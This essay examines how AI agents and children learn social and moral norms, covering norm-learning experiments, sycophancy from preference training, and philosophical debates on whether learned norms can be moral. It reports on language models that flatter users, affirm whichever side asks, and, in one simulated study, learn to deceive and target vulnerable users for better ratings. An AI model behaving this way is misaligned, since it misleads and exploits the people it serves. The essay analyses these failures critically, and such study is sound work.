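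The newcomer learns less from its own successes, because an accepted message doesn't show which part mattered. To find out, it would have to leave something out and risk a refusal, and it has little reason to do so while copying carries no penalty.

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which alone would take up about half the limit. In experiments on over-imitation, preschoolers copied a useless step less when doing so meant a material loss. The models did not seem to become more selective, although their prompts mentioned the limit. They answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the most successful model, both measures fell by more than half.

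### Why Sol seemed harder to distract

Li and colleagues got a better result from a similar test. They took eight norms that Sol had followed perfectly and also made all the scripted agents do something irrelevant, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. Sol still followed six of the eight norms perfectly but did worse on the other two, each of which banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way.

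Sol is a far more capable model than Gemma-3 4B, and probably than the models that did most of the rewriting for it. Sol also had clearer feedback, because a red cross appears on one agent immediately after one move, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message of up to 200 words. And Li and colleagues used only norms that Sol had already mastered.

The researchers also measured different things. In NormGym, Sol could copy every pause and still count as fully successful if it finished its errand without breaking the norm, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted the copying. Sol's six perfect scores therefore don't show that it ignored the irrelevant behaviour, although Li and colleagues report that it never mistook this behaviour for the norm. NormGym was the harder test in one respect, because all the scripted agents shared the same irrelevant behaviour, so Sol couldn't dismiss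 it as one agent's habit. Running Sol in both settings and counting how often it copies would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

### What made-up norms leave open

Because the norms are arbitrary, a model can't pass just by remembering what it has read. But nobody suffers when an agent leaves by the wrong door, so neither test shows whether a model can learn from a victim's distress or tell a moral norm from a convention. And a model that avoids red crosses may only be predicting sanctions.

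Some of NormGym's 50 norms would be objectionable in real life. Six assign doors or seats by social group, for example by making agents in orange shirts sit at the top left and those in green at the bottom left. A model succeeds by complying with these norms. In a real café, a robot with the same skill could learn to seat customers by ethnic group as readily as it learned where the queue starts.

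Models may also learn moral norms differently because they start with strong priors about them. A model that assigns a high probability to a norm against hitting may need only one angry reaction to confirm it. The same prior could make the model slow to learn that a particular group allows hitting, which many people would consider an advantage.

A test of moral learning in a language model could use Smetana's method of giving acts made-up names. Some acts would hurt another agent and others would not, and the group would punish some of each kind. If the model later avoided the harmful acts even when nobody punished them, it would have learned from more than the sanctions.

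### User ratings as a reward

A reaction in NormGym affects what a model does in the current session, while reactions during training change the model itself. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then apply *preference training*, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training can encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval.

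The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

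An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If they make up half, the honest answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The model would then learn to flatter, even though neither the answers nor the users' opinions of them had changed.

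The users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive ratings. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

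Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Such behaviour is easy to miss, since a developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The experiment shows that models can learn this behaviour from ratings, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

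A model can also become more sycophantic without any user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training a model to sound warm raised its error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

### Does flattery come from approval or from imitation?

Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's highest-rated answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic. Training will tend to make sycophancy more common if 40% of the highest-rated answers are sycophantic, and rarer if only 20% are.

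Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards.

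The clearest example comes from the personal-advice test, where one model, SmolLM3, scored 41% before it learned to imitate example answers, 77% afterwards, and 74% after preference training. The 41% is less certain because a model that has only learned to predict text often gives incoherent answers, which the researchers had to leave out. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the flattery came from copying what others had written, not from reactions to the model's own answers. Approval may have shaped the examples indirectly, since people choose which answers are worth imitating.

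These findings don't contradict OpenAI's account, because the three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and none of them learned from the ratings OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one group found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but that this result did not replicate in OpenAI's models of that kind.

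Whether a model learns flattery from approval also depends on who gives the approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements about pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and in many of these cases agreement was appropriate.

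The collections differed much more when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A user who has just defended their own conduct has a personal stake in the reply, much like the victim's sister who gets angry at the hitter whatever the group thinks. A developer who treats such votes as evidence of a shared moral norm could be training the model to satisfy people's wish to be in the right.

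Developers can also replace human raters with a model that grades answers against written criteria, but this may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with one trained on criteria that played them down. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

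In moral disputes, a sycophantic model may support whoever is asking. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Two flatmates who asked separately about the same quarrel could both be told they were right. Such a model is better at predicting what each flatmate wants to hear than at applying a norm to their quarrel.

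Giving a model more information about the user can make this worse without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. Conversations that revealed a different person's background also increased it, whereas long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it. The models therefore seem to respond to social context in general as well as to information about a particular user.

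## Philosophical arguments about whether learned norms can be moral norms

A language model that tells both flatmates they were right has learned what each of them approves of, but not which of them behaved badly. People who learn from acts and reactions may have a similar problem, because they learn which norms a community treats as binding, and those norms can be terrible. In a slave society, most free people may believe that a slave owes his master obedience, regardless of what officials say. That is a moral norm in the psychological sense used so far, but philosophers also ask whether anyone really ought to follow it.

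### From what people approve of to what is right

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start describing how things ought to be. "Everyone in this playground gets angry at children who hit" does not imply "you ought not to hit" without another premise, such as "you ought not to do things that make everyone angry". That premise is itself about what people ought to do. It is also a poor one, since everyone might get just as angry at a child who befriends an outcast. Further observations make the learner more certain about who gets angry, but they don't supply the missing premise.

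This objection applies to some designs for artificial agents. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes an agent that learns to classify acts as right, wrong or neutral from data on how people typically behave. If most people in the data cheat on their taxes, the agent has no obvious way to learn that cheating is wrong. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, avoid this particular mistake. Their program learns from sentences such as "People often run in the park" and "You should share with others", and it stores how common an act is separately from whether it is permitted, so it can record that cheating is both common and impermissible.

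Olson and Forbus's program separates descriptive norms from injunctive ones, which they present as the difference between "is" and "ought". But the program takes its verdicts from what its teachers tell it, and "My teachers say that cheating is impermissible" is still a fact about the teachers. Hume's objection that an "ought" doesn't follow from facts alone therefore applies to both kinds of norm.

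The philosopher Jesse Prinz tries to close the gap with an account of moral judgement. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he argues that to think an act wrong is to have a lasting tendency to feel angry or disgusted when someone else does it, and guilty or ashamed when one does it oneself. Parents and peers train these feelings, for instance by punishing a child or withdrawing affection. If this is all that wrongness involves, hitting is wrong for a child who has come to feel guilty about hitting and angry at people who hit. This follows from facts about the child's psychology, without a further premise.

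The drawback of Prinz's view is that it implies relativism. Suppose a slaveholder grew up feeling no disapproval of whipping, and an abolitionist grew up to be horrified by it. On this view, he would speak truly when he calls whipping permissible, and she would speak truly when she calls it wrong. They wouldn't be contradicting each other, just as two people don't when one likes olives and the other doesn't.

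Prinz accepts this, but argues that people can still criticise a morality for relying on false beliefs or contradicting itself. The abolitionist can therefore challenge the many false claims that defenders of slavery made about the people they enslaved. But these criticisms don't help her against a slaveholder who has his facts right, is consistent and doesn't care. Prinz must also explain why some offenders with psychopathy judge moral dilemmas much as other people do. He might say that they only repeat what others call wrong.

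Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes what makes learning moral by listing features that rival moral theories share, without deciding which theory is correct. Moral thinking is impartial and general, treats like cases alike, doesn't depend on anyone's special authority, and guides what people think and do. It also treats harm and benefit to everyone affected as important in their own right. A learner whose evaluations come to have these features is learning morality, whether it ends up closer to Kant or to the utilitarians.

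Railton thinks ordinary learning could produce such evaluations, and compares them with maps. A rat in a maze forms a map that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing, because this helps it find short cuts. Similarly, a child can predict people better if its picture of who helps and harms whom isn't centred on itself. Even when an adult favours the child, it is useful for the child to notice the favouritism, because the adult may favour someone else later.

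But a confidence trickster also has an accurate picture of other people's interests. Railton therefore needs evidence that learners care about those interests. He cites toddlers who help without reward, and an experiment in which adults paid more to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. He also cites infants' preference for helpers over hinderers, but this evidence has become much weaker since 37 laboratories failed to find that preference in the hill scene.

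His most interesting example is the "independent vegetarian". From about the age of six, some children refuse to eat meat although their families eat it. They mention animals' suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do when explaining why they don't eat meat. These children aren't copying their parents or trying to please them, though they may have heard about vegetarianism elsewhere. The example can't show how often children reject the norms around them, because the researchers selected these children for having done so. But it suggests that a learner's concern for others can lead it to reject a norm that everyone at home follows.

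Railton doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is" either, because his list of features already includes concern about harm. He points out that beliefs about causes have a similar gap. Past burns don't logically imply that the next flame will burn, but people expect it to, and correct such expectations when they fail. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a victim's cry can correct a child who expected a push not to hurt, but it can't disprove the child's belief that the victim's pain doesn't matter.

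Hume's point therefore holds, but much can still be learned. A learner that already accepts suffering as a reason against an act can discover by watching and listening which acts cause suffering, how much, and to whom. People who disagree about meat or corporal punishment often disagree about these facts.

### Growing up in a cruel society

A community can also keep a learner from discovering who suffers, or teach it to ignore those who do. Balkenius and colleagues concede that their robot's morality would depend on where it "spends its formative years". They distinguish acting on what one thinks is right, which a robot could learn to do, from acting in a way that is ultimately right, which philosophers are still discussing. They would still call the robot moral if it acted consistently with its own emotions and its understanding of causes.

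That standard seems too generous. A robot raised among slaveholders might consistently help them catch runaways, and feel something like pride when they praised it. The robot also learns from victims, so the runaways' distress would count against this. But if it spends its days with the owners, it will see much more praise than distress. Even in ordinary student groups, some people punish those who contribute most, so a learner can't assume sanctions favour good behaviour.

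Railton acknowledges that a learner's picture of society can only be as good as its sample of experience, and that everyone is born into one family in one social position. He uses this to explain *implicit bias*, meaning quick associations about social groups that may differ from a person's stated views. Children from a group that others look down on often acquire the same negative stereotypes about it as everyone else. They seem to learn the social hierarchy from what they see, since if they only favoured people like themselves, they should favour their own group.

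According to the research Railton reviews, people lose some of this bias when they work with members of the other group towards a common goal and take their perspective. But a learner may never get the chance to do this, as when a slaveholder's son spends every day with enslaved people but never works with them as equals.

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) offers a way for learners to improve on their teachers, though Smith first accepts how much learners depend on them. He thinks that a person who grew up completely alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face. A person in society has a mirror in other people's reactions. He sees that they approve of some things he does and dislike others, and he starts to look at his conduct as they do.

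Other people's reactions can mislead, though. Onlookers often don't know why someone acted, friends are too kind, and people who lose by a fair decision resent it anyway. In an early edition of the book, Smith says people begin by hoping to please everyone, find that they can't, and learn to set up a judge in their own minds. He calls this judge the *impartial spectator*, an imagined onlooker who knows the relevant facts and has nothing to gain or lose. People who want to know whether they acted well can then ask how this onlooker would feel about it, and not just how their neighbours do.

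The spectator also allows Smith to distinguish wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. He says people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely". Suppose a woman's colleagues thank her for a gift that somebody else sent. She should be delighted if she only wants praise, but if she also wants to deserve it, their thanks will embarrass her and she will probably correct the mistake. Similarly, a learner that forecasts only real people's reactions will hit when nobody is watching, while one that cares about the spectator's reaction has a reason to hold back even then, because the spectator always knows what it has done.

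### Is the impartial spectator learned too?

On Smith's account, people acquire the impartial spectator through experience, so it could have the same prejudices as the people they learned from. But a learner can also discover how prejudice works and correct for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate how wrong acts are from 0 to 10. In quarrels over land, wages and inheritance, those who profit from an act rate it 4 points lower on average than those who don't. Everyone in the learner's town profits from slavery, and they rate whipping a slave at 1. A learner that averages these ratings will also arrive at 1. A learner that has noticed the effect of profit can add 4 points and arrive at 5, a harsher judgement than anyone it has met would give. It does this using only what it learned in the town, by applying a lesson from one kind of dispute to another.

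The correction works only if the learner suspects that profit influences opinions about slavery as it does opinions about land. Even then, removing the effect of profit isn't enough if the learner has also learned not to count the slave among the people whose perspective matters. Smith's spectator is supposed to sympathise with everyone affected, but a learner brought up to regard some people as property may never try to imagine how they feel.

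Smith acknowledged that custom could mislead even careful thinkers. His example is ancient Greece, where parents left unwanted newborns to die and both Plato and Aristotle accepted the practice. He thought that custom could corrupt people's judgement of particular practices but not of conduct in general, because a society in which people usually behaved this badly could not survive. He also admitted that the inner judge can waver when everyone else condemns us, even if we did nothing wrong.

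Smith's answer works well when some onlookers are biased or badly informed, because a learner can compare them with others, but less well when the whole society shares an error. Even then, the learner may discover the error by reasoning from cases that the society judges better.

### Whether children know more than anyone taught them

Smith and Railton assume that experience can supply a learner with moral distinctions. The philosophers John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer doubt this, arguing that children's moral knowledge goes well beyond the evidence available to them, so part of it must be innate.

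In a standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone stops or diverts it. Most people think pushing a man into its path to stop it is worse than diverting it onto a side track where it will kill a man. One explanation is that people follow the *doctrine of double effect*, which treats harm used as a means as worse than equal harm that is only a side effect. To follow this doctrine, they have to keep track of goals, means, side effects and unwanted physical contact. Few parents could state the principle, let alone teach it.

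Noam Chomsky had argued in the same way that children learn their native language too easily, and from too little evidence, to be working out its grammar from scratch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes the moral version of the theory, in which humans are born with the capacity for moral judgement and some basic limits on its content, and culture then selects among the moralities these limits allow.

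Shaun Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that the evidence is better than it looks. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the reply with a child who makes a classmate cry, either deliberately, to create a diversion, or as a side effect of setting off a fire alarm. If adults object only to cases of the first kind, a child can infer that the rule covers only intended harm, without anyone mentioning means or side effects. If half of all foreseeable harm is a side effect, Bayesian reasoning from five examples of violations, all of them intended, favours the narrower rule by 32 to 1.

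Defenders of innate knowledge have several answers. Nichols assumes a learner who already has concepts such as intention, cause and wrongness, and he doesn't explain where these come from. He also shows that children could learn the distinction this way, which isn't evidence that they do. The morality that children eventually acquire contains much more than a few prohibitions. It allows for self-defence and honest mistakes, and sometimes requires people to rescue others or avoid unreasonable risks to their safety.

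May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that children who see adults object to such wrongs will infer broader rules. But a full account would have to predict which rules children will treat as broad and which as narrow. Researchers could test such an account by recording what particular children hear, as Dahl did, and later asking the same children about cases nobody had discussed with them.

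Nichols has therefore weakened the claim that children couldn't learn such distinctions, but he hasn't shown that they learn all of them. Whether the distinctions are learned or innate matters less for their moral authority than it may seem. In *Is Morality Innate*, which argues against an innate moral faculty, Prinz remarks that believing in one is an optimistic doctrine that makes humans appear nobler. But as Railton says, an idea isn't correct just because it is innate. Evolution could have made people ready to distrust strangers as easily as it could have made them reluctant to push strangers in front of trolleys.

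Learning a rule rationally doesn't make it correct. May objects that Nichols's learners mostly have evidence about what their parents or society call a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. Nichols suggests that people treat a rule as universal when everyone agrees about it, and as relative when they find that others disagree. He compares this to how a child in Australia may assume that July is a winter month everywhere, until she hears people in films call it a summer month and concludes that the answer depends on the hemisphere. In a town where nobody questions slavery, a child who reasons this way would rationally conclude that slavery is permissible everywhere.

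Greene (2017), replying to Railton, argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions still need to give a reason to trust those intuitions.

### A theory with no separate moral kind

It may be a mistake to look for a special moral authority. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. This definition covers both norms against hitting and norms about funeral clothes, and they don't define moral norms separately. They note that people have given minor differences of ritual great moral importance, and even fought wars over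 them. They think norms are largely arbitrary, but allow that some, such as those needed for cooperation, probably aren't.

Leibo and colleagues model a person as having something like a language model in their brain. When Alice has to act, she in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Her answer depends on the culture she has absorbed and on what she remembers. People learn part of what is expected from sanctions, often ones aimed at someone else. If a man tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

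Leibo and colleagues could explain why children believe hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, although this belief looks like a problem for their theory. People object to hitting in nearly every place a child knows, whereas rules about clothes change between school and the beach. A child who has learned this pattern would expect a teacher's permission to matter more for clothes. Moral norms would then differ from conventions only in how widely and consistently people enforce them.

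Smetana's preschoolers are harder to explain this way. They judged made-up acts by whether the acts made another child cry, although they had never seen anyone sanction those acts. They could have generalised from familiar acts that make people cry, but even that would suggest that harm has a special role in the pattern they had learned.

### Dissent and reform

Moral dissent is a harder case for the theory. Suppose an abolitionist lives in a town where people whip slaves and shun anyone who objects. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, whipping slaves is normative in that town, but objecting to it is not.

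Leibo and colleagues can still explain why she objects. People belong to several communities at once, and she may also be a Quaker, a mother and a reader of pamphlets from another town. When she asks what a person like her does, she may conclude that such a person protests. Leibo and colleagues say that demands for reform often appeal to identity like this. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of the theory, also says that behaviour can be appropriate because of the history of a particular relationship. This would account for Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim, but not for an objection to the enslavement of people one has never met.

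The theory provides no sense in which the abolitionist was right before she won. If enough people join her and shun those who whip, whipping stops being normative. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a committed minority changed a whole group's convention once it grew beyond about 25%. But a minority of the same size could presumably bring slavery back by the same process, and both events would count as norm change under the theory.

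This becomes a flaw if somebody uses the theory to decide how an artificial agent ought to behave, rather than to explain behaviour. An agent designed to do whatever the surrounding sanctions support would whip slaves in the first town and stop when the majority changed its mind.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and argue about, from implicit norms, which have become automatic through repetition. They make the testable claim that implicit norms are no more likely to change in the direction of sound arguments than of unsound ones.

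The growing acceptance of gay people in the United States has several competing explanations. May emphasises consistency. Many people loved a daughter or a friend who later came out as gay, and found that they couldn't respect her relationship while condemning others like it. They changed their minds without an authority telling them to, and the change happened across age groups and religious denominations. Railton attributes the change to a better sample. Once gay people were more open, others realised they already knew and worked with some of them. Leibo and colleagues could say that repeated friendly contact slowly replaced an old pattern.

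Railton's research on bias is some evidence against repetition alone as the explanation, because shared projects and taking the other person's perspective reduced bias more than mere exposure did. But a shared project also provides many friendly encounters, so the explanations are hard to separate. Consistency can't be the full explanation either, because a father who discovers that his views conflict can restore consistency by rejecting his daughter, and some fathers do. The learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model has the same option.

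Leibo and colleagues' own theory allows argument to matter indirectly, because explicit norms can become implicit if people repeat them often enough. For example, an abolitionist could persuade people to adopt a stated rule, and their children could grow up following it without thinking. Sound arguments would have an advantage if people preferred them when deciding which rules to adopt.

Leibo and colleagues regard standards of reasoning as norms too, which communities maintain through sanctions. For example, an economist who ignores the standards of economics will have papers rejected. But they also recognise that some communities, such as scientists, have standards that depend on feedback from the physical world. The abolitionist can therefore appeal to more than her own community's idea of a good argument. If slaveholders claim that slaves feel less pain than other people, she can show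 that they are wrong with evidence that doesn't depend on who would shun her for saying so.

The independent vegetarians suggest how dissent can begin without any unlearned moral knowledge. A child may learn from everyone around them not to hurt the dog, notice that pigs suffer too, and stop eating bacon. All of this reasoning could come from experience. A learner that notices a conflict between two learned norms can use one to challenge the other. That makes reform possible, but it doesn't settle which norm should be given up.

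### Whether fixed rules would do better

If learners can absorb cruelty from those around them, designers may prefer to write the most important norms into an artificial agent. A robot with a fixed rule against whipping people would refuse to do it even if onlookers cheered. Tennant and colleagues add that designers can translate a moral framework into such rules, and that regulators can easily oversee a system that follows them. People who will live with the robot can also read the rules and object to them, which they can't do with millions of learned numbers.

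Balkenius and colleagues are sceptical of rules like Asimov's, because such rules work only if the robot understands them fully, foresees the consequences of its acts, reasons perfectly and always perceives the situation correctly. They say that a robot that learned what harm is from real situations will be able to detect those situations again. This is too optimistic, because a robot that learned about harm from crying children in a playground might fail to recognise it in an adult who suffers quietly.

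Their criticism of rules is stronger than this defence of learning. Railton takes a similar point from Hume, that having an abstract rule isn't enough to apply it. If a robot needs a second rule to tell when the first applies, it will need a third to tell when the second applies, and so on. At some point it must recognise a blow as a blow without using another rule. The argument holds whether designers write the rule, evolution supplies it or a parent teaches it, so every agent that follows rules also needs some ability to recognise the cases where they apply.

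Even a robot with excellent perception would meet situations that its rules don't cover. Tennant and colleagues point out that "harm" means different things in different environments. A surgical robot has to cut people, and a robot that cares for the elderly can harm someone by repeating a secret. Rules also leave out preferences that people have never managed to put into words.

Two rules that apply to the same situation can conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck because every move it could make risks breaking one of its laws, and its failure to do its job puts its human colleagues in danger. Tennant and colleagues report that researchers have since observed similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots. Ranking the rules by importance would prevent some deadlocks, but people disagree about the ranking.

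They also disagree about the rules themselves. Tennant and colleagues leave open who should choose an agent's values, and treat the values as interchangeable parts that a user can supply. A fixed rule protects people from a cruel society only if the people who write it are better than that society. The United States' Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, explicitly required officials to help return people to slavery. A robot built to follow the law would have obeyed the Act, but one that had learned to respond to suffering might have hesitated.

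Hybrid designs deal with some of these difficulties. Woodgate and colleagues, for example, built concern for the worst-off into their berry-sharing agents as a reward rather than an absolute rule. An agent could weigh this concern against other needs, so a conflict between them need not stop it from acting. The agents could also find ways to help that no designer had listed.

A language model that follows written instructions is arguably a hybrid as well. Tennant and colleagues class an instruction such as "protect people's privacy" as a top-down rule, but the model has to interpret "privacy" using what it learned from text. The designer therefore does not have to define the word for every situation, but the rule works only as well as the model understands it.

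Suppose, for example, that designers give a robot a fixed rule against causing harm and let it learn from onlookers' reactions what counts as harm. In the slaveholding town, onlookers object to nine in ten blows against free people but only one in a hundred against slaves. The robot will learn that whipping a slave is hardly ever harmful, so it can whip slaves and still follow its rule. The designers could have it learn from the victims' reactions instead, which would help a great deal. But they would then have decided whose reactions count, which is one of the moral questions they had hoped the robot would learn to answer.

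The designers of a hybrid must also decide whether its fixed principles or its learned norms take priority. If the fixed principles always do, the robot can't correct its designers' mistakes by learning. If learning can revise the principles, a cruel community can gradually weaken them. Designers could fix a few principles, such as a ban on torture, and let the robot learn everything else from the people around it. But they would still have to choose those principles in advance, and their choice could reflect their own moral mistakes. A slaveholding designer, for example, might well have chosen respect for property and counted enslaved people as property.
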